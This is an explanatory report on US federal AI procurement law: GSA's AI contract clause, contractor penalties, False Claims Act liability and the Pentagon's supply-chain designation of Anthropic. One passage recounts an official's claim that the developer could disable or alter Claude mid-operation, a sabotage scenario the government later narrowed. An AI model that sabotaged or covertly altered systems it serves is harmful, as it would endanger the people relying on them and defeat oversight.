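The final clause gives a contractor seven days to tell the government about a "material change that materially increases" biased output, weakens safety guardrails or makes answers less truthful. The March draft had the same deadline but did not require the change itself to be material, so the contractor now has more room to decide that nothing needs reporting. The Energy Department's clause is stricter because it requires notice before the change. GSA's contractors must also report their own material violations within 72 hours, according to Wiley.

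Every draft kept the government's right to test. The government can run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. The March draft required the contractor to supply the tools for these assessments and let the government keep its questions and methods secret. Secrecy would address the concern that developers train their models on the test, but the government would still need staff who can write a good one.

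GSA made suspension easier in the final text. The June draft allowed a suspension until the contractor fixed the problem, which implied that there had to be a problem. The final text lets the government suspend use "at any time". Under the March version, a contractor that lost its contract for violating the Unbiased AI Principles had to pay all reasonable costs of removing the system, but the final clause caps these decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order.

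### How neutrality became "reasonable efforts"

The March draft copied the Unbiased AI Principles almost directly from the executive order, including the ban on intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's outputs. But it only required the contractor to make "commercial efforts" to meet them. GSA deleted those words in the second draft, in June, and Jenner & Block identify the neutrality terms as the one area where that draft was stricter than the first.

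Several kinds of company objected. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the critics of the neutrality terms or of the treatment of open-source AI. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that a company that only integrates someone else's model cannot guarantee that the model is neutral. The Business Software Alliance wanted the clause to limit the duty to "commercially reasonable efforts" and to recognise that the government, as the customer, shares responsibility for what a model does. Speakers at the July session also raised the principles, according to an Alston & Bird summary.

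GSA gave them most of what they wanted. According to Will, it mostly dropped the term "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on partisan judgments. A contractor must now use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to answer factual questions and to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity.

The sentence is also badly drafted. In the March version, the AI system "must acknowledge uncertainty" where reliable information is incomplete. GSA kept those words but made the contractor the subject. Read literally, the sentence now requires the company itself to acknowledge uncertainty, and the "reasonable efforts" limit does not apply to that duty. GSA presumably did not mean this, and a court would probably read the sentence sensibly, but the flaw is odd in a text that went through two rounds of comments.

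To prove a breach, the government would have to show that the contractor's efforts were unreasonable, perhaps because it ignored a known fault that other companies routinely fix. A false answer alone would not be enough. An honest company can accept this duty much more easily than a promise that its model is truthful, but the duty is also much harder to enforce, because the company holds most of the evidence of how it behaved.

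Some commenters were relieved by the final clause, but Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, found that they still worried about how it would work in practice. OMB's M-26-04 still requires agencies to include terms on both principles when they buy a language model, but after the changes, GSA's clause covers factual answers and says almost nothing about neutrality. An agency that orders through GSA and relies on that clause alone would probably have to add its own neutrality term.

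### Does the president have the power to do this?

A president who sets conditions for contractors usually relies on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949. Congress passed the act to give the government an "economical and efficient" system for buying things. It lets the president prescribe the policies he considers necessary to carry it out, but courts disagree about how far that authority extends.

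The leading case on a president's power to set conditions for federal contracts, *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), concerned soft law. In 1978 President Carter had voluntary standards for wage and price increases but no power to make them compulsory, so he ordered agencies to deny large contracts to companies that did not comply. Unions sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the order. It held that a president's conditions must have a "sufficiently close nexus" to economy and efficiency in procurement. The wage and price standards met this test because they were likely to reduce what the government paid. The court added that its ruling did not give the president unlimited power to set such conditions.

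President Biden tested the limit in September 2021 with an order that led to a COVID-19 vaccine requirement for contractors' employees. The government argued that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days, so contractors would finish on time and at lower cost. Three federal appeals courts, the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits, concluded that he had probably exceeded his authority. The Sixth Circuit read the statute as letting a president make the government's own purchasing more efficient, but not impose medical requirements on contractors' staff on the grounds that healthier staff are more productive. The Fifth Circuit added that a policy this important needed clearer permission from Congress.

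The Ninth Circuit disagreed in April 2023 and found that the contractor mandate met the *Kahn* test. President Biden revoked the mandate the next month, and the court later vacated its decision because the dispute was over. The Supreme Court never ruled on the mandate.

GSA's AI clause is much easier to defend in court than the vaccine requirement because most of it concerns the product the government is buying. An agency that pays for a research assistant has an obvious economic interest in accurate answers and in keeping its data private. Even the judges who rejected the vaccine mandate would have little reason to object to that. The March ban on foreign AI tools in a contractor's back office was more open to challenge because it regulated how a company worked rather than what it delivered. The neutrality requirement falls between the two. The government can argue that slanted answers mislead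 officials and lead to bad decisions, but this is harder to connect to savings than a lower price is.

### Did GSA need public comment first?

The statute that governs most federal rulemaking exempts contracts from its comment requirement. Congress partly filled this gap with a procurement statute, 41 U.S.C. 1707. Section 1707 requires an agency to publish a procurement policy for comment at least 60 days before it takes effect if the policy concerns the spending of appropriated funds and has either a significant effect outside the agency or a significant cost for contractors. Officials can waive the 60-day period in urgent circumstances, but the policy is then only temporary.

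Calling something a deviation does not obviously avoid this, because the statute covers policies and procedures as well as regulations. The Koses memo makes that argument harder for GSA because it describes the GSAR, in nearly the statute's own words, as having "a significant effect beyond the internal operating procedures of GSA".

GSA's original plan was therefore risky. It would have put the March draft into contracts after a few weeks of comments sent to the schedule office. The June notice, GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), fixed much of the problem. GSA gave the public 47 days to comment and warned that a deviation might follow, and the clause became mandatory 124 days after publication.

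A challenger could still argue that GSA never published the final wording for comment. In ordinary rulemaking, courts allow changes that the public could have anticipated from the proposal. Most of the changes would pass that test because companies had asked for them. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) also reports that the final language reflects requests from industry. The right to suspend a model at any time is more vulnerable to challenge because it made the clause harsher. GSA has promised a formal rulemaking with another comment period but has not given a date. In the meantime, a company can protest a solicitation that contains the clause, normally before bids are due.

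### The viewpoint objection

The First Amendment generally forbids the government to punish people for their opinions, and the Supreme Court has applied this rule to conditions on government funding. Congress had required groups that received funding for HIV work to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court struck down that condition because it controlled what the groups said outside the programme the government was funding.

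A critic of the neutrality principle can make a similar argument. Developers express judgments when they decide how a model should discuss race or sex. The executive order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma but nothing from the other side of politics, so it appears to penalize one set of views. Because training a separate model for the government is expensive, a developer that wants federal contracts may change the model that everyone uses.

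The government answers that it is acting as a customer. The executive order says that the federal government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market but is obligated not to buy models that sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideology. The best precedent for this view is *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court let the government fund family-planning clinics on the condition that the funded projects did not counsel patients about abortion. On this view, an agency can choose a chatbot just as it can decide what goes into a history pamphlet it commissions.

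The argument depends largely on whether the condition applies only to the product the government receives. The March draft prohibited partisan judgments in "Data Outputs", which GSA defined as material the system produced in performing the contract. A developer could have complied by giving its government version separate instructions, without changing the public one. The government's case is strong if that works, but the 2013 case becomes much more relevant if the only way to comply is to retrain the model for everyone. Neither precedent involved a product that writes its own text, and courts have not settled how far a model's answers count as its developer's speech.

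The final wording avoids most of this dispute, since few people would call a duty to attempt factual accuracy an attack on a viewpoint. But officials can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at their discretion. A future case may concern how they used those powers, and a developer that suspected a political motive would struggle to prove it without seeing the test.

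### There is still no government-wide clause

As of early December 2026, the FAR itself appears to contain no general clause on buying AI. In late October, industry and legal experts were still asking the FAR Council, which oversees the regulation, to set standards (Federal News Network, *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI*, 2026). There was also no acquisition rule on how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids.

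The Council could act faster than formal rulemaking allows. Agencies have used deviations to adopt another new clause, FAR 52.222-90, before any formal rule was issued. GSA told its contracting officers to add that clause to its master contracts and to state that it covers both existing and future orders.

GSA's AI clause can still apply widely because so many agencies buy through GSA. The agency planned to include it in Refresh 34 of the schedule, set for 6 November, but after two earlier delays, the planned date should not be taken as proof of adoption. Agencies that buy directly write their own terms. The same language model could therefore be subject to a contractual ban on systematic political bias at the Energy Department, while a contractor selling it through GSA promises only reasonable efforts to get the facts right.

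## What happens to a supplier that breaks the clause?

A supplier that breaks an AI clause will usually hear first from the contracting officer, who can ask it to fix the problem. The government can then cancel the contract, bar the company from future work or sue it for fraud. The harsher penalties generally require more evidence, and the contracting officer does not decide whether to bar or sue the company.

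| Penalty | Who decides | What the government has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective action | The contracting officer | The product or its documents do not meet the contract |
| Suspension of use | The agency | Nothing, under GSA's clause |
| Termination for default | The contracting officer, then a board or court on appeal | A serious breach, usually after a chance to fix it |
| Decommissioning costs | The contracting officer | A valid termination for noncompliance, and the costs |
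| Poor performance rating | The officials who oversee the contract | Facts that support the rating |
| Suspension or debarment | A separate official at the agency | For suspension, adequate evidence and an immediate need to act; for debarment, that a ground for it more likely than not exists |
| False Claims Act liability | A federal court | A false claim, knowledge and materiality, each more likely than not |

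### Penalties under the contract

If a model card is missing or a test has failed, the contracting officer can normally require the contractor to correct the problem at its own expense. If the contractor can't, the government can often pay less. GSA's clause also allows suspension at any time, which costs contractors most when they charge by use.

The government can end almost any contract for its own convenience, but it must then pay for the work done and the reasonable costs of stopping. If it terminates for default instead, the contractor loses most of that money and may have to cover the extra cost of a replacement. The government must prove the default, and if it fails on appeal, the termination usually becomes one for convenience. A contracting officer with debatable evidence of political bias therefore has a good reason to choose convenience from the start, since it removes the model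 without a lawsuit about what neutrality means. It also leaves no public finding that anybody broke the clause. Some of this may change, because the FAR Council has proposed new rules on terminations, according to Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations*.

A supplier owes decommissioning costs only if the agency terminates the contract because the supplier is at fault. Executive Order 14319 (Federal Register, 2025) also requires the agency to give the supplier "a reasonable period to cure" the breach before terminating. Under GSA's cap, a supplier that loses a $1 million order would owe at most $250,000 for removing its model.

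A poor rating can cost a contractor more than that, because officials record performance in a shared database that other agencies consult when they choose between bidders. The contractor can comment on a rating and ask for a review. But agencies normally have to rate only contracts above a dollar threshold, so a $1 chatbot deal might never get a rating.

Debarment bars a company from new contracts across the executive branch, usually for up to three years. Suspension has the same effect while an investigation or court case continues. Both are meant to protect the government from unreliable suppliers, not to punish them, so a company that replaces the managers responsible and fixes its testing can often avoid them. The Pentagon used separate supply-chain powers to exclude Anthropic in 2026.

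### What the False Claims Act requires

The False Claims Act, passed in 1863 to deal with suppliers who were cheating the Union Army, now applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or causes somebody else to submit one. It can therefore apply to an AI developer that sells through a reseller and never invoices the government. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234* describes a similar case. Swiss Automation, which made parts for the defense contractors that held the government contracts, settled allegations that its poor security had caused false claims.

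A claim is plainly false if a company bills for 100 software licences and delivers 80. It can also be false because the company certified that it had followed a rule when it had not. Under a third theory, implied certification, the claim can be false even if the company never mentioned the rule, because asking for payment implied that it had complied.

The company must also have acted knowingly, which under the Act includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth as well as actual knowledge. The Act does not require an intent to defraud. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that knowledge depends on what the defendant believed at the time, so a company can't defend itself with a reading of the rule that its lawyers thought of later. This standard protects an honest AI developer reasonably well, because false answers that the developer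 doesn't know about are not fraud. A manager who sees failing bias tests and sends the agency passing ones, however, is acting knowingly.

The Justice Department can sue on its own, but private whistleblowers start many cases by filing a complaint under seal. The department then investigates and decides whether to take over the case. The whistleblower normally receives 15–25% of the recovery if it does and 25–30% if it doesn't. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held that these whistleblower suits are unconstitutional. The case went to appeal, and whistleblower settlements have continued since.

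### Escobar and the materiality label

M-26-04 addresses the last requirement, materiality. The leading case is *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). Yarushka Rivera, a teenager insured by Medicaid, died of a seizure after treatment at a Massachusetts mental-health clinic. Her parents sued under the False Claims Act after learning that many of the staff lacked the required licences and supervision, although the clinic had billed Medicaid with codes for specific kinds of treatment and staff.

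The Supreme Court unanimously accepted implied certification, at least where a claim makes specific statements about what the company provided and leaves out a violation that makes those statements misleading. But it said the violation must also be material, a test it called "demanding". The government had argued that any requirement is material if the company knows the government could refuse payment over it. The Court objected that, under that rule, if the government told health providers to use American-made staplers, a provider with foreign ones would be committing fraud every time it billed for therapy.

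Under *Escobar*, a contract's statement that a requirement is a condition of payment is relevant to whether a violation is material, but does not settle it. Courts also consider whether the violation was minor, whether it was central to the bargain, and above all how the government responds when it finds out. A violation is probably material if officials consistently refuse to pay over it, but full payment by officials who know about it is very strong evidence that it isn't.

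OMB tells agencies in M-26-04 to identify requirements as "material to eligibility and payment under the contract" to support a termination for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. That passage doesn't mention the False Claims Act, whereas President Trump's Executive Order 14173, of January 2025, required contractors to agree that compliance with anti-discrimination law was material for the purposes of that Act. But OMB's wording is close to the Act's test for materiality, and Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) warned vendors that breaking a "material" requirement could lead to fraud liability or debarment as well as termination.

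OMB attaches the label to the two lists of disclosures, such as the model card, the feedback channel and the results of bias evaluations, but not to the principles of truth-seeking and neutrality themselves. An agency could label those as well. Even then, a prosecutor would find it very hard to prove that a company knew its model was ideologically slanted, and much easier to prove that it reported a test it never ran.

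Labelling a contract requirement material would not be enough to prove that it is. A feedback inbox is probably too minor to qualify, even if the agency labels it material. Invented bias scores look more serious, especially if the agency chose the model because of them. But if the agency discovered the invention and still paid the next six invoices, the vendor's lawyers would cite those payments as evidence that the scores were not material. Hickok's complaint that agencies kept buying Grok after public criticism points to the same weakness. Under *Escobar*, however, the government must actually know of the violation for continued payment to count as strong evidence, and an advocacy group's letter may not be enough to show that it knew.

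The rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne used this defense in a cybersecurity case, arguing that the government knew much of the defense industry fell short of the security rules but kept awarding contracts anyway. In 2022 a judge let the dispute over materiality go to trial. Aerojet settled for $9 million on the second day, so no jury decided the issue.

### What a false test result could cost

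A hypothetical reseller supplies an agency with a language-model assistant for $200,000 a month over two years, or $4.8 million in all. The contract requires a bias and accuracy test of every new model version and labels the results material to payment. After six months the developer replaces the model. The reseller skips the test, reports a pass and sends 18 more invoices, worth $3.6 million.

Under the Act, the supplier owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $28,000 for each false claim. For 18 false invoices, the penalties total roughly $252,000 to $504,000. The damages depend on what the untested model was worth.

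| What the court decides about the model | Government's loss | Tripled | Total with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 10% less than the price | $360,000 | $1.08 million | $1.33–1.58 million |
| Worth nothing to the agency | $3.6 million | $10.8 million | $11.05–11.30 million |

The first row is more plausible if the assistant worked and people used it. A losing defendant also pays a successful whistleblower's legal costs. A company that reports itself promptly and cooperates can ask for double damages instead of triple. Most companies settle for less than the maximum. The reseller in the first row would pay $720,000 at twice the loss.

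The Act punishes the false report much more than the missing test, so there would hardly be a fraud case if the reseller had told the agency it had skipped the test and the agency had kept paying.

Triple damages also have little force over the $1 deals, because they would come to only three dollars. The penalty for each claim would still apply, but a large developer would barely notice it. At that price, the company has more to fear from debarment and bad publicity.

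### The precedent in defense cybersecurity

No AI clause is old enough to show how these penalties work in practice. The closest precedent is NIST Special Publication 800-171, first published in 2015. It explains how a company should protect sensitive but unclassified government information, such as technical drawings, on its own computers. The Defense Department uses a version with 110 requirements, including rules on who can log in and how to respond to an intrusion.

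The Defense Department made these requirements binding through a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, in its supplement to the FAR. Cohen Seglias' *Contractor Settles False Claim Allegations Over Cybersecurity Violations* explains that the clause requires "adequate security" and makes the NIST requirements the minimum. Contractors had until the end of 2017 to implement them. This duty is much more specific than truth-seeking, and the department could count how many of the requirements a company had implemented.

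For several years, the Defense Department mostly took contractors' word that they had the required security controls. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors had not consistently implemented them, including basic ones such as strong passwords and multifactor authentication. From late 2020, two more clauses required contractors to file a score and cooperate if the government wanted to check it, though in most cases they still scored themselves. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most of the requirements it hasn't met, so a score can be negative. In a 2022 survey of 300 defense contractors, commissioned by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, 87% had a score below 70.

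The logistics company LOGZONE gave itself the maximum compliance score of 110 in October 2021. Government assessors later visited and gave it –170. The lowest possible score is –203, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*. Crowell & Moring's *Logged Out* (2026) notes that the assessors finished in February 2024 and that the alleged violations continued until March 2025, so the company apparently took at least another year to comply fully.

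The Justice Department began its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative in October 2021 to use the False Claims Act against companies that misrepresent their security. Its settlements with defense suppliers and research institutions include these:

| Company or institution | Year | Amount | How the case began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2022 | $9 million | Whistleblower |
| Penn State University | 2024 | $1.25 million | Whistleblower |
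| MORSECORP | 2025 | $4.6 million | Whistleblower |
| Raytheon, RTX and Nightwing | 2025 | $8.4 million | Whistleblower |
| Aero Turbine and Gallant Capital | 2025 | $1.75 million | Self-disclosure |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | 2025 | $875,000 | Whistleblowers |
| Swiss Automation | 2025 | $421,234 | Whistleblower |
| LOGZONE | 2026 | $507,144 | Government audit |
| Honeywell Aerospace | 2026 | $2.04 million | Whistleblower |

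These nine settlements total about $29 million. More than 200,000 companies supply the Pentagon, so the chance of having to pay has been small. The cost to those that did pay varied enormously relative to their income. LOGZONE paid about three-quarters of the $682,000 it had earned from its two Navy contracts. RTX's share of an $8.4 million settlement was tiny compared with its annual sales of more than $80 billion.

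The LOGZONE and Honeywell settlements were each about twice the amount counted as restitution. LOGZONE paid exactly double the $253,572 that the government counted. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Honeywell Settlement Agreement* (2026), the multiple is 2.1. The former Honeywell employee who brought that case receives $375,823, according to GRC Report, or about 18% of the total.

Nightwing was drawn into the dispute even though it acquired the Raytheon unit in 2024, after the conduct the U.S. Department of Justice described, which took place between 2015 and 2021. Mayer Brown (2026) concludes that a buyer should investigate a target's exposure before the deal. The same could apply to a company that buys an AI contractor that has invented test results. Reporting a problem early seems to help. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Settles Cybersecurity FCA Claims with PE Firm and Government Contractors*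 reports that Aero Turbine and its private-equity owner received credit for disclosing their own failures.

Another 2025 settlement is more like the sale of an AI model because it concerned the product rather than the seller's own network. Illumina, a biotechnology company, paid $9.8 million over allegations that it sold gene-sequencing machines with weak software security to federal agencies. Hogan Lovells stresses that the department did not think its claims required an actual attack or breach. By the same reasoning, a vendor that lied about testing its model could be liable even if nobody had shown that the model was biased.

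All of these cases settled without a finding of liability. They show that companies will pay to end such claims, but not that a court would find every missing security control material under *Escobar*.

### Outside certification and its suspension

By 2019, the Defense Department had concluded that self-assessment was not enough. It created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to add verification, according to DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026). After years of revision, the programme began to appear in contracts on 10 November 2025. Its first phase relied mainly on self-assessments, but a senior company official had to affirm the result, which gives a prosecutor a signed statement to compare with the facts. The second phase would have required many contractors to pass an assessment by an accredited outside firm from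 10 November 2026.

The Pentagon suspended the second phase in July, four months before it was due. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that officials feared it would drive companies, particularly small ones, out of the defense industry. Contractors must still meet the NIST requirements and assess themselves, and the government can still send its own assessors. By September the department had received more than 1,100 responses to a request for comments, and over half of the respondents supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Many of them would have had to pay for the assessments, so their support is not very surprising. In October a task force outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

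Self-assessed scores can be far too high. MORSECORP reported a score of 104 before an outside consultant put it at –142, and it did not correct the record until after it received a subpoena. But settlements like this one are a very biased sample, because the Justice Department has no reason to sue a contractor whose score was accurate. We can't use them to estimate how much the average company exaggerates.

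There is less evidence on whether verification makes companies more secure, and suspending the second phase removed the best chance to find out. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reports that average self-assessment scores rose to a record in August 2026, while contractors doubted their accuracy. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, describes two surveys with similar findings, both from companies in the compliance business. The higher scores may reflect better security or greater skill at filling in the form.

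The prospect of certification had some effect that outlasted the deadline. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey by Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments. Most respondents were still working towards the certificate or already had it, and their spending had mostly not changed. Some had presumably spent too much to stop, and others may have expected the requirement to return.

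GSA's AI clause is roughly where defense cybersecurity was before CMMC. Contractors show compliance through flowdowns, subcontractor attestations and records of their due diligence, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause has no equivalent of the 110-point score used in defense cybersecurity, so an outside assessor would have little to score. The Pentagon found outside certification too burdensome even with a scored standard and years of preparation, so a similar scheme for AI clauses would probably meet the same objection sooner.

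### No public AI case so far

As of early December 2026, no agency appears to have publicly terminated a contract for violating the Unbiased AI Principles, and no fraud case based on them has become public. The Energy Department's and GSA's clauses are both only months old, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence of how either will work. Agencies also do not always publicise terminations, and a termination for convenience would not need to mention the principles.

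Fraud cases take even longer. The whistleblower in the Aerojet case, the company's former head of cybersecurity, sued in 2015 and waited almost seven years for the settlement. An employee who knows that a vendor invented its bias scores could already have filed a complaint, but the public would not know about it while it was under seal.

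## Can a government buyer override a developer's own limits on use?

A government buyer cannot rewrite a developer's terms of use on its own, but it can refuse to buy until the developer drops them. In early 2026 the Pentagon went further and declared Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply-chain risk under two statutes after the company insisted on keeping two limits on military use. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other.

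### The Pentagon's principles and Anthropic's two limits

In February 2020, the Defense Department, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, adopted five ethical principles requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that starts behaving in unintended ways. The principles guide the department's own staff and don't rule out any particular use, and outsiders can't sue over them. A separate directive requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban weapons that select their own targets.

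Anthropic's limits were narrower and more definite. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes their history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and special versions called Claude Gov since March 2025. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

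These limits existed only in writing. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or block a forbidden use, so it would have learned of a violation only if someone told it. The Pentagon had also worked under the limits without apparent difficulty. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

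Anthropic defended the two limits on different grounds. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. On surveillance, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, agencies can often buy location records from data brokers without a warrant. Analysts can read only a limited number of these records, but a model could combine millions to show where people go and whom they meet, perhaps without breaking any law.

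### "Any lawful use"

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this a general policy in a memorandum instructing the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Like an OMB memorandum, this bound the department's buyers and not the companies, which could still refuse to sign. GSA put similar language into its March draft.

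Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would treat Claude as a danger to the military, or invoke the Defense Production Act, a statute that can compel companies to supply goods essential to national security.

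Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude even for unrelated work, such as answering customers' emails.

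In early March, the Pentagon formally told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the restriction into current and future contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts because the designations rested on two statutes, and challenges under only one of them go directly to an appeals court. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under the 2018 act has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

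| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 defense statute | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation of covered technology |
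| Court that heard the challenge | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |

### Why the San Francisco court found retaliation

The First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work because of what they say in public. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas county had ended its contract with a trash hauler who criticised the county commissioners. The Supreme Court held that contractors have protection similar to that of public employees. Courts weigh the contractor's right to speak against the government's interest in running its operations well, a test called the Pickering balance.

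The ordinary retaliation test is less favourable to the government. A plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government must then prove that it would have responded the same way even without the speech.

Lin applied the ordinary test because the government had gone far beyond ending a contract by banning Anthropic from all federal work and trying to cut it off from the military's other suppliers. She added that Anthropic would also win under the Pickering balance.

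The government argued that it was reacting to Anthropic's negotiating position and would have assessed the same risk if the company had stayed quiet. Anthropic's final refusal and its public statement came on the same day, so the timing doesn't show which one the government was reacting to. The officials' written statements are better evidence. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". The designation was based entirely on a four-page risk memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations. Michael listed Anthropic's insistence on its terms as one source of risk, but he also wrote that the risk had grown because the company was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

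The memorandum was dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. On 4 March, after the designation was complete, Michael emailed Anthropic a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." According to news reports in April, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy Anthropic's newer Mythos model. Lin thought officials would not behave this way toward a company they suspected of sabotage.

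The government's technical case also narrowed during the lawsuit. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during a military operation. Anthropic answered that a deployed model is static and that it cannot access one inside the Pentagon's systems. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. A week later Michael discussed only the risk of model updates, and the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic in particular.

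Lin found several other violations:

- **Due process.** Anthropic had no chance to respond before the government excluded it, and the government showed no emergency that would justify this. Since the memorandum misunderstood how Claude works, a warning and a reply might have corrected it.
- **The statutory definition.** Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary will secretly sabotage a system. Openly insisting on a contract term is a different kind of conduct.
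- **Procedure.** Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but the record contained no discussion of any. The department's own regulations required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, and the assessment came from Michael instead.
- **The ban on commercial activity.** The government admitted that no statute authorised it.

Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his powers, and it failed to prove its case against some of the agencies. Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude. The department can still end its contracts lawfully and choose another supplier, as it could have in February.

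### Why the D.C. Circuit disagreed

The D.C. Circuit had already declined in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

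In September, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation. Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for concluding that the continued integration of Claude into its systems was a national-security risk covered by the 2018 act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims.

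The main dispute was whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. Anthropic argued that Congress had meant the act for hostile states and other bad actors. The majority relied on the ordinary meanings of the verbs in the definition. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" to mean decline to grant or allow. A developer that limits what its model may do, and so declines to allow some uses, can fit both meanings without wishing to harm the United States. Under this reading, the act concerns "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, considers the ruling a troubling precedent.

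Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. In passages quoted by CCIA, she argued that Congress was targeting "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She wrote that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable. Clearinghouse's summary says she argued that Anthropic did fit the definition, but that contradicts her own words, and the summary probably omits a "not" by mistake.

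The text gives the majority some support. The 2018 act covers "any person", while the 2010 statute requires an adversary. Congress also attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, the introduction of unwanted functions, which suggests that the other items do not require malice. Henderson's side can reply that courts usually read a general phrase such as "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words around it, which here begin with "sabotage".

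Her reading seems more plausible, mainly because the majority's would also cover companies that set routine limits in their licenses. A mapping company that licenses its data for navigation but not for targeting declines to allow a use, and so does a software company that limits the number of users. The Pentagon would still have to find a national-security risk before excluding either company, but the majority's deference on such findings weakens that requirement.

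The two rulings are partly compatible, since Lin was interpreting a different statute and was also reviewing the government-wide ban. But they conflict on the Constitution. Lin held that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, and the D.C. Circuit saw no constitutional violation in a designation that Hegseth made on the same day over the same dispute. In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's sales to civilian agencies and to the contractors' other businesses.

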